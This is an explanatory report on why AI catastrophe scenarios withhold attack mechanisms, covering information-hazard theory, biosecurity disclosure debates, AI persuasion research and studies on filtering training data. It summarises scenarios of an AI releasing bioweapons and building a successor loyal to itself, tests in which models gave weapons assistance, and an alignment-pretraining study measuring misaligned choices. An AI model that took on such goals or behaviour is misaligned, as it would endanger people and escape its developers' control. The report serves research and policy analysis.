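# Information hazard norms and the attack mechanisms missing from public AI catastrophe scenarios

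## Information hazards, threat models and public scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional AI company, with two endings. In one, an AI system releases biological weapons in major cities in 2030, and almost everyone dies. The passage is a few sentences long and contains almost nothing about how the AI designed or made the pathogens.

Gaps like this are common in writing about AI catastrophe, and some of them are deliberate. Many people who work on the subject follow an informal norm against describing in detail how an attack through biology, computer systems or manipulation would work, because the description might help an attacker or end up in an AI model's training data. As a result, someone outside the field who wants to know how serious the danger is has to judge an argument that doesn't fully explain how the attack would work, and often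 cannot tell why the explanation is missing.

### What counts as an information hazard

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside harm from false information. In a catastrophe scenario, the mechanism is the causal route by which an AI system, or a person using one, would bring about the harm. An author who withholds the mechanism as an information hazard is therefore also claiming that it would work, or that enough of it would.

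Claims that information is too dangerous to publish can be wrong. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. When other laboratories received the strain, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

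The definition also does not settle what anyone should publish. Bostrom lists the ways knowledge can cause harm and explicitly declines to weigh those harms against the benefits of knowledge.

Bostrom's catalogue sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and a few of those forms come up often in arguments about AI. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the code of a household burglar alarm. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specific data. For example, a burglar who learns that people leave spare keys under doormats can check every house in the street. Bostrom points out that the general idea may be all the guidance a sufficiently skilled person needs, and sometimes it helps just to have proof that something is possible.

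An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to information that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless options, and anything that points to the promising ones saves them work. Conspicuous secrecy can also draw attention. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Bostrom's account, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, an author who announces that they know of a terrible method but will not describe it may help others find it.

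Information hazards are a matter of degree. Lewis and colleagues suggest judging a piece of information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous to publish. The hazard also depends on who reads the information, since the same fact may be dangerous in the hands of a state with laboratories but useless to a terrorist without them.

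### Threat models, scenarios and uplift

"Threat model" is a computer security term. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack on and the defence of something such as an application or a body of data. People who write about AI risk use the term more loosely, to mean an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which mechanism, and against which defences.

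A scenario follows one path to an outcome, and its author may mean it as an illustration, a forecast or something in between. *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy but still called its story one of many possible futures. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail gives people a specific hypothesis to examine. Detail lowers the probability quickly, since a story with ten independent turns, each 80 per cent likely, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening as told.

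Some scenarios are not meant as forecasts. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercises revealed decision points and gaps in institutions. For that purpose, the virus mostly has to be plausible enough for the players to take it seriously, and they might learn nearly as much if its design were biologically impossible.

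A threat model has no such latitude. If its mechanism is wrong, defenders guard the wrong door.

Writers use these terms differently. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use "scenario building" to mean mapping the causal pathways from a hazard to a harm, so their scenarios are close to what this report calls a threat model. They distinguish this from risk estimation, which assigns a probability and a size of harm to the steps of the pathway. They argue that people often do the two separately, and end up with estimates for whatever has data and scenarios that have no estimates.

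Uplift is how much a piece of information or a tool increases an attacker's chance of success. If two attempts in a hundred succeed without the tool and three in a hundred succeed with it, the uplift is one percentage point. Jackson and colleagues also describe a broader use in models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, where uplift can mean more attackers, more attacks per attacker, better odds at individual steps or greater damage. In both uses, uplift is a difference, so checking it requires knowing what would have happened without the AI.

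### When an estimate depends on a mechanism

Whether a missing mechanism matters depends a good deal on how the author arrived at the risk estimate.

Take the most explicit kind. Jackson and colleagues summarise a framework by Malcolm Murray and others that builds an estimate from three components, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt completes every step × harm if it does

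Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has four steps. Given success at the earlier steps, three of them each have a 50 per cent chance of success and the fourth has a 10 per cent chance. An attempt then succeeds a little over 1 per cent of the time. If an unpublished trick raises the fourth step's chance to 90 per cent, an attempt succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. The change to that one step multiplies the overall estimate by nine, and a reader who does not know the trick cannot check the increase.

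Other estimates depend on there being many routes to the same outcome. With ten independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If any one route proves unworkable, the figure falls only to 37 per cent, so an author can keep a favourite mechanism private without weakening the estimate much. Withholding the main route matters much more if it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding and the other nine have 0.1 per cent each, because the total is then about 41 per cent with it and 1 per cent without it.

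That calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that modellers can rarely justify the assumption. Ten routes that all need the same scarce piece of equipment are closer to one route, and a critic who has only their names may not be able to see that.

Some estimates hardly involve mechanisms. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of a very capable AI to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. A novice playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. If the case for AI catastrophe works the same way, a critic who refutes one proposed attack has refuted only one guess at the AI's strategy. The argument then depends on other premises, chiefly that the gap in ability is large enough and that a winning strategy exists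 at all, and a critic can dispute those without knowing any secrets.

Before judging whether a withheld mechanism is sound, it helps to ask how the estimate would change if it were not. Authors do not always make this easy to work out.

### Three levels of detail

"The author gave no details" can mean several things, so this reference uses a three-level scale. An author can name a mechanism, outline it step by step, or give usable instructions. The scale was made for this reference and is not an established standard.

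The warded lock, an old design, is a safe example. Its fixed metal guards (the wards) block any key whose cut does not match them. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of lock-picking contests in Victorian Britain, explains that by the late eighteenth century people increasingly thought this design inadequate, and that makers of better locks turned to moving guards, as in a lock Barron patented in 1778. Warded locks had two well-known weaknesses. A thief could take an impression of the wards through the keyhole and cut a matching key, or reach past the wards with a simple hooked tool and move the bolt directly.

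| Level | What the text contains | What a critic can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | "A thief can open a warded lock without its key." | Has anything like this happened before? Would the feared loss follow if it were true? | Whether it works, and what would stop it |
| Outlined | The wards block keys but do not protect the bolt, so a tool that gets past them can move it. | Does each step fit what is known about locks? Which step is the hardest? Would a different design defeat it? | How often it works, how long it takes, how much skill it needs |
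| Usable instructions | Tools, measurements, the order of movements, how to correct mistakes | Does it work when someone tries it, and how often? | Whether the test resembles real conditions |

A critic gains most from moving from the first row to the second. Someone who has only the name can say little more than that thieves have opened locks before. With the outline, the same person can see that the attack exploits fixed guards and can ask whether a lock with moving ones would stop it. The critic can raise this substantive objection without anyone publishing a manual.

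The last row adds the possibility of a test, though a test can leave much in dispute. In 1851 the American lock-maker Alfred Hobbs picked a Chubb lock that many had thought impossible to pick, then did it again before an audience. Most observers accepted the result, but Chubb's firm disputed it. Three years later Chubb's foreman picked one of Hobbs's locks, and Hobbs replied that it was a cheap model with a flaw he had already disclosed and corrected. Churchill's account shows that both sides went on arguing about which version of a lock counted and whether the conditions had been fair.

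The boundaries between the levels are fuzzy. An outline for a layperson may be close to instructions for a locksmith, which is Bostrom's point about idea hazards. A text can also treat different steps at different levels. The short summary of *AI 2027* only names a bioweapon, while the full version outlines how the AI releases it but does not explain its design or production. People have long disagreed about whether even an outline of a weakness should be made public. Hobbs and Dodd argued for openness in the first chapter of *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853).

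### Other reasons for silence

Authors also leave mechanisms out for reasons that have little to do with this norm.

Sometimes the state decides whether research can be shared. Lewis and colleagues note that many governments presume scientific research should stay open and handle exceptions through security classification or export control, as the Dutch government tried to do with research on making bird flu more transmissible. The motive may be the same as in the voluntary norm, but an official makes the decision and can enforce it. Under the norm, authors decide for themselves, so two authors with the same information may decide differently.

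Commercial secrecy is another reason for withholding information. The Linda Hall Library observes that lock-makers did not publish books revealing the secrets of their locks. Commercial interest is enough to explain this, without any concern about information hazards. An AI company that keeps a safety test private may be protecting the public, its product, or both.

An author today who can describe a weakness in a particular company's system also has a legal reason to be careful, apart from what an attacker might learn. In 1854 the same Chubb foreman, John Goater, picked a lock by a maker named Parnell in front of a crowd at the Crystal Palace. Parnell claimed that someone must have tampered with the lock and, according to Churchill, won the libel case that followed.

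Concern for reputation is a less visible reason to leave out detail. Bostrom describes a "signaling hazard": serious academics may avoid topics that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. A detailed story about how a machine kills everyone carries some of that risk, and an author may trim it to avoid sounding like a novelist. *AI 2027* is fairly candid about this. It does not depict an AI that can talk anyone into anything, partly because such claims invite scepticism and partly because its authors were not sure even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person.

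The second reason, not knowing the answer, is probably the hardest to distinguish from the norm. An author who has worked out a mechanism but will not print it can write exactly the same sentence about an AI releasing a pathogen as an author who has no idea how it would be done. A mechanism therefore counts as withheld here only if an author says that they know it, or could describe it further, and have chosen not to publish it. Even then, an outsider has to take the author's word for it.

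## The case for keeping attack routes from human readers

An author who knows how an attack would work and keeps quiet about it is usually relying on an argument about readers. It has four premises:

1. Some readers want to do harm.
2. A description would give those readers something they lack.
3. The people who could build defences are few, and an author can tell them privately.
4. Nobody can take a publication back.

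Most of the careful writing on this comes from biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent deliberate and accidental releases of dangerous organisms. The field has something close to a written version of the norm. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) advise people on an introductory course not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology, to stick to well-known historical cases, and to consult others before publishing anything. If a discussion needs a frightening disease, they suggest treating it as a black box, such as a virus that kills 99 per cent of the people it infects, spreads like measles and resists every vaccine, without speculating about the biology behind it.

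The guidance allows people to name a threat, but often not to outline it. For example, anyone could say that some sellers of synthetic DNA fail to screen their orders, but should not list the companies. Some experienced people in the field disagree with parts of the guidance, as it predicted.

### Who might misuse a description

Some people want to cause mass harm. The journalist Peter Bergen reviews the record in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Such groups are rare, but the case for withholding attack routes holds even if only a few exist.

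It is less clear how hard such people would try. Bergen notes that terrorists tend to stay with methods that work. The gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016 without any training from a terrorist group. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI held Bruce Ivins, a leading US government biological weapons researcher, solely responsible. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity specialists by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Expert 4 says that if bad people are not going to try very hard, much of the concern about misuse is overblown, but admits to having no good numbers on this. Defenders of the norm can reply that a pandemic would be so much worse than a shooting that even rare attempts matter. That is reasonable, but their case then depends more on whether an attempt could succeed.

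A reader can also be dangerous without being malicious. *Bioinfohazards*, a forum post by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, treats careless readers as a separate category. In 1997 a lethal rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it, presumably because they wanted fewer rabbits. The premise could therefore be broadened to say that some readers will act on a description when they shouldn't.

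### What a description would add

Most of the disagreement is about whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, but its sarin killed only 13 people, even in a crowded, enclosed space. The Islamic State at one point had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, but the mustard gas it produced was weak. Bergen concludes that the barriers to entry were too high for these groups to build a true weapon of mass destruction. If those barriers were skill, equipment and organisation, a few paragraphs in an AI scenario would hardly have lowered them.

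However, information can sometimes substitute for other resources. Lewis and colleagues argue that a group held back by the lack of another resource gains most from information that makes up for it. They also mention that much laboratory know-how is tacit, meaning that scientists learn it by practice and seldom write it down, and that this may be an important barrier to misuse.

Crawford and colleagues give separate reasons to worry about sharing ideas and sharing implementation details. Biosecurity researchers are often better educated or more creative than would-be attackers, and probably outnumber them, so they are likely to think of things that attackers would not. As for details, Crawford and colleagues think that DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making knowledge, rather than hands-on skill, the bottleneck.

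Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours interviews disagrees. The expert says virologists need decades of specialised training to work with a single family of viruses, and that anyone who sets out to invent a new virus that kills a billion people is out of their mind.

AI may be weakening that reply. Bergen cites research by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen of them produced information that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. These results don't show whether a reader could have carried out the advice.

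AI could strengthen or weaken the case for withholding attack ideas. The case is stronger if AI mainly supplies skill, because good ideas are then what attackers lack, and weaker if AI also supplies the ideas, because withholding one then protects less. Bakerlee and Alexanian are relaxed about public discussion of how well language models explain classic biological weapons, but more cautious about discussing whether models can come up with new ones.

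### Do attackers already know?

A common objection is that silence only keeps the information from honest people. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours interviews argues that an adversary able to exploit advances in biotechnology can probably read the scientific literature too, so a published warning adds nothing, while an adversary without that ability will find it very hard to use the idea.

The dilemma leaves out people in the middle, such as a trained microbiologist who has never thought about weapons, or an angry amateur who can get skilled help. Lewis and colleagues would say that whether to disclose an insight depends on which attackers one expects. A few sophisticated attackers will probably rediscover anything that is easy to discover, so others may as well benefit from it. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may never reach even an easy insight alone.

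Publicizing an attack route also creates an attention hazard, because it can give people a reason to look up information that was already available. The evidence people cite most often for this is a message from inside al-Qaeda.

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, sent a message to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee. He had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked these weapons, for all their extreme danger, until "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings that they were simple to make. The message survived on a computer that a looter in Kabul sold to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the newspaper said that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic. The journalist Alan Cullison published the text in *The Atlantic*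 in 2004, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it at length in CTC Sentinel's *Revisiting al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program*.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have had the US defence secretary William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound package of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, says instead that Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo prompted al-Qaeda's interest. Both may have played a part. One leader's explanation to a colleague is good evidence but not a full history of the decision.

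Western warnings may have given al-Qaeda an interest in biological weapons, but they did not give it the means to develop them. The programme that followed started in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri relied on a microbiologist who could not obtain a dangerous strain, and dropped him in 2000. The replacement had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar when the US-led invasion began in 2001.

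The message supports the norm less clearly than people tend to assume. Al-Zawahiri mentioned claims that the weapons were easy to make, but no technical detail, in describing the statements that caught his attention. An author who names a terrible weapon but omits how it would work also omits the obstacles, and may end up with something like Cohen's bag of sugar.

In the 80,000 Hours interviews, Expert 5 complains that a weapon someone could build in a garage in two months to kill a billion people sounds amazing to a person who wants to cause harm. The real project would take two years and a lot of money, and would probably end in arrest, so Expert 5 would talk more about that reality. But a determined reader could also use an honest list of obstacles to learn what to work on.

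Expert 11 has the same worry but wants less discussion of any kind, and would share even some broad categories of threat only with selected audiences. By that standard, just naming a mechanism can reveal too much. Expert 11 points out that in the early 1940s, the possibility of an atomic bomb was itself among the most closely guarded secrets. Lewis and colleagues give an older example: when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that the West thought them useful and went on to develop its own.

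### Telling defenders privately

Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that defenders often need the specifics. Better indoor air, protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines would help against a wide range of diseases, including ones nobody has described. They would bet that decisions about priorities rarely depend on the details of a speculative future threat. When the details do matter, an author can take them to the few people who could develop a countermeasure.

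It is hard to know who should have access to dangerous information. When botulinum researchers kept their toxin's sequence out of public databases, they also severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. Expert 5 describes a similar problem with orders for synthetic DNA. Company staff have to judge whether a sequence is dangerous, but the government shares with them only some of the sequences that it believes could cause harm.

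Sometimes the person who can help is someone the author would never have thought of telling. Crawford and colleagues recount that in 1972 a graduate student mentioned to other students that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A scientist called Pollack heard about it and warned the student's supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus caused tumours in small animals. The laboratory had not fully thought through the danger until then.

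Several people 80,000 Hours interviewed think private circles work badly in practice. Expert 3 found it hard even to define the problem after joining the field, because colleagues would not spell it out, and doubts that a small group of people with similar backgrounds will solve it. Expert 2, who works in government, can get sensitive information to policymakers but says academics struggle to do the same. Expert 9 thinks public warnings are sometimes the only way to get political action and money, as with the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

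Information also leaks from private groups. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage even small, trusted groups from inventing threats, partly because it is hard to know whom to trust. They mention Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow while working at the CIA, and Ivins, who had also passed vetting.

A more flexible version of the norm varies the level of detail by audience. Expert 6 would be factual and detailed with national security professionals, more generic with the wider biosecurity community, and might avoid the subject of misuse altogether with the general public. This makes sense for a biologist with a new finding, but it is awkward for people who write AI scenarios, because they are often trying to convince the general public.

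Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the biotechnology paper, replied to a post by Crawford and colleagues that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion in biosecurity. Many topics are politically delicate, and a clumsy newcomer can alienate the officials whose support a good proposal needs.

### Why publication is different from other mistakes

Published information can become more dangerous as technology improves, even if its author judged the risks correctly at the time. When scientists put the smallpox genome online, nobody could build a virus from its sequence. DNA synthesis later became cheap, which made the published genome more dangerous. Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours interviews recalls that an influential 2004 report by the US National Academies favoured making all pathogen sequences public, and thinks this advice no longer holds.

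Withholding an attack route is easier to reverse than publishing it, because someone who says nothing this year can still publish next year. Waiting therefore looks sensible whenever the danger is unclear. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard can do far more harm than overestimating it.

Bakerlee and Alexanian give a rough estimate of how much early publication could increase risk. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and suppose that it will become widely known in ten years whatever anyone does. Publishing the design today would then lengthen the world's exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a catastrophe.

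That last step appears to be a mistake. In their set-up, 5 per cent is the design's share of the risk, so publication raises the total risk by 2.5 per cent in relative terms. If the chance of a catastrophe over those 30 years were 4 per cent, it would rise to 4.1 per cent. That increase is still a great deal of expected harm from one article, but it makes a weaker case against publication than the original figure did, and a large benefit to defenders could outweigh it.

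If one writer withholds an attack route, somebody else will probably publish it, but perhaps not for a long time. Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, even though the idea seemed so obvious in hindsight that Thomas Henry Huxley thought himself extremely stupid for not having seen it.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. If a defence takes fifteen years to develop and silence delays the start by a decade, that time cannot be recovered. Silence also works only if it begins early. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta how his team had made bird flu contagious between mammals. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing the work, and governments, the World Health Organization and professional societies joined the argument. Lewis and colleagues warn that public disputes like this show bad actors which approaches experts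 consider particularly dangerous. The best time to decide whether to disclose a result is therefore before it is out, although that is also when people know least about how dangerous it is.

### One optimist is enough

Bakerlee and Alexanian write that twenty-four people may think of a dangerous idea and keep it to themselves, but it only takes the twenty-fifth to spread it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the general problem. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is good for the group, even though they all want what is best.

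Suppose that publishing a certain finding would do more harm than good, and that anyone who discovers it has a 90 per cent chance of realising this and withholding it. With one discoverer, the chance of publication is 10 per cent. With five who judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With twenty-five, it is about 93 per cent. The risk grows even though nobody is reckless, because the most optimistic discoverer decides whether the finding is published.

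Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone, and consider three ways to put it into practice. If the five discoverers decided by majority vote, the finding would get out only if at least three of them were wrong, and the chance of that is a little under 1 per cent.

Giving each member a veto is riskier than holding a vote. Suppose the finding is in fact worth publishing, each of the five still has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, and any one of them can block it. The group will then suppress something useful about 41 per cent of the time. This is the same curse in reverse, and it may affect some communities. Crawford and colleagues complain that calling "Info hazard!" can end a discussion by itself, and that nobody can ask for the reasons because these might be hazardous too.

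All of these figures rest on the assumption that people make their mistakes independently. Five researchers who learned to think about the problem from the same few documents may all make the same mistake, and a vote would then correct very little.

Critics have also questioned whether the model fits real life. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle. Another post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), suggests that people may already conform more than they would if they reasoned alone, and so may already be near the right level. If so, adding a deliberate rule to this instinct would produce too much silence.

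Someone deciding whether to publish an attack route would do well to ask a few people who think differently. A respected colleague's objection is good evidence against publishing, but treating every objection as final brings back the problem with vetoes.

### Biology, software and persuasion

The 30-year example assumes that nobody can repair the weakness. Suppose instead that defenders need one year to fix it once they know about it. Publishing today then exposes the world for a year, and waiting for someone to rediscover the weakness only delays that year of exposure. If the author tells the defenders privately and publishes after the repair, the world may avoid the exposure.

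Bakerlee and Alexanian observe that people can usually patch a software vulnerability with some effort, while a specific weakness in a biological system will often be vastly harder to fix. Security researchers customarily report a flaw to the software's maker, allow time for a repair, and then publish the details, so outsiders can eventually check the claim. A biologist who waited for a repair before publishing might never get to publish.

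| | Biology | Software | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders fix the weakness? | Rarely, and slowly | Usually, with some effort | No reliable fix so far |
| What does an attacker need besides the description? | Skill, equipment and time | Sometimes only a computer | An AI model and people willing to talk to it |
| What do researchers tend to publish? | The threat, often without the route | The details, after a repair | The method, sometimes without all the data |

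Software can be a hard case too. A repair protects only the people who install it, and some equipment never gets updates. Misuse can also be much easier. Lewis and colleagues note that one individual could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Publishing a flaw before a repair is available can therefore do damage very quickly.

Research on manipulation is hard to explain in terms of repair. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The models shifted people's political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

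The researchers attribute the models' success to giving people far more information. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, against about 12 when the researchers restricted it to human message lengths and typing speeds. With those restrictions, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The published material gives more detail than this outline of a mechanism. Hackenburg and colleagues released the word-for-word instructions they gave the models, their analysis code, replication data and 24 example conversations. They withheld the other transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work. They did so because the conversations often contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with how well they worked could help someone train a more persuasive model.

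The second reason is an information hazard argument, and it leaves outsiders with an unusually clear idea of what is missing. They can rerun the statistics, but for most of the conversations they can't count the factual claims again, and much of the explanation depends on that count.

No one has a fix for AI persuasion. People in the study were largely unable to tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate, and the researchers note that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in earlier work. If researchers published attack methods only when the weaknesses could be fixed, they would be as guarded about persuasion as they are about biology. They are probably more open about persuasion because publication adds little and each use does little harm. Packing a conversation with facts is not a secret technique, and most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points straight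 after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted people again months later. Researchers might well publish less about a method that could reliably make someone hand over control of a power station.

### What people could do now, and what only an AI could do

The discussion so far has been about dangerous human readers. Many AI catastrophe scenarios describe attacks that no person could carry out, so the argument about uplift is much weaker for those attacks.

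A good description of an attack that a skilled group could attempt this year might well improve the group's odds. But if an attack requires an AI far beyond any that exists, even a detailed description gives a terrorist no uplift, because he has no chance of success with or without it.

Withholding attack routes would do little to hinder the AI. Lewis and colleagues argue that sophisticated attackers will probably rediscover whatever is easy to discover. That seems even more likely for a system that is better at research than any human, though this extends their reasoning, which was not about AI. Whether published attack routes could still matter to a model trained on them is a separate question.

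Attacks that people cannot carry out today may become possible later. Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel that Stanford scientists announced in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to humans. The work still needs special laboratories, but a few years ago an author might reasonably have classed AI-designed viruses as a problem for the distant future. Anyone who publishes a mechanism because only an advanced AI could use it is also predicting what people will be able to do with the AI tools of the next decade.

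The other complication is that a single story often contains both kinds of mechanism. For example, an AI might win the trust of officials, gain control of automated laboratories and then release a pathogen. The pathogen's design might help a human attacker, so uplift is a good reason to leave it out. An account of how the AI won the officials' trust or took over the laboratories would be of little use to a terrorist, unless the takeover depended on a software flaw that exists today. A sceptic would particularly want to examine these steps, because they are where a program on a server becomes able to act in the world. An author needs some reason other than uplift to keep them private as well.

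## The case for keeping attack routes out of training data

AI models also learn from published text, so an author may have a reason to leave out attack routes apart from any concern about human readers. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the public internet. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training. A catastrophe scenario published online may well end up in the pretraining data.

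This leads to two worries that people often merge. A model might learn a dangerous fact or idea from the scenario, then pass it on to a user or act on it. It might also learn from stories of treacherous AI how an AI is likely to behave, and then behave that way. The two worries rest on different evidence and would require an author to cut different passages.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

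If hazardous text makes models more dangerous, removing it before pretraining should make them safer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got the ordinary data. For the others, the researchers first removed biology documents that could help with weapons.

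The filtering started with a list of about 6,000 suspicious terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the non-profit that led the work. Any document containing at least two of the terms was a candidate for removal. The stricter filter removed all of these candidates, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of them to a small classifier, a model that could tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required.

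The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test on topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

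The effects of filtering were also hard to reverse with further training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can train it on whatever they like. This usually undoes safeguards that developers add after pretraining within a few hundred steps. The effects of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant biology.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A model with a search tool could find such a passage itself. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. They point out that a person with a search tool could look the information up directly, so the model would add little help. That is less reassuring if the worry is an AI acting on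 its own.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data for a medium-sized model. Its accuracy on questions about dangerous topics fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, or by about three questions in a hundred. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because guessing would score 25 per cent, and the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third. That margin was only 8.7 percentage points before the filtering.

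Their experience also shows how hard it is to tell which documents are dangerous. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made results slightly worse when they added it to the real filter.

Filtering training data produces one model with the same gaps for every user, which is a problem for a vaccine laboratory that needs the virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that the research firm AE Studio developed with the company (covered in the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things*, July 2026). The method adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology group changes, so the knowledge is stored there. The developer can then delete that group for most users and keep it for trusted ones.

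The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject. But they measured how well the models predicted text, not what anyone could do with them. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and it warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

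Outsiders know little about what developers filter. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which mentions filtering out "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such things. An author deciding whether to publish a passage therefore can't know whether developers would remove it anyway.

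### Learning how an AI behaves

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He asked for experiments to test this, first on a small scale and then at an AI company. Turner describes the problem as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

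Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The baseline was the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. For the second version, they removed most discussion of AI from the data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary data and added artificial documents, such as research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one set and well in the other.

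Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered a choice between an aligned action, meaning one in line with what people want from an AI, and a misaligned one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, a story in which an AI tries to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to its developers. In the question based on that part of the story, the model has to design its successor and choose whose values to build in.

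The researchers wrote the artificial documents to match questions drawn from articles, and kept back questions drawn from textbooks to see whether any effect would spread. These were the results before post-training:

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
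| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

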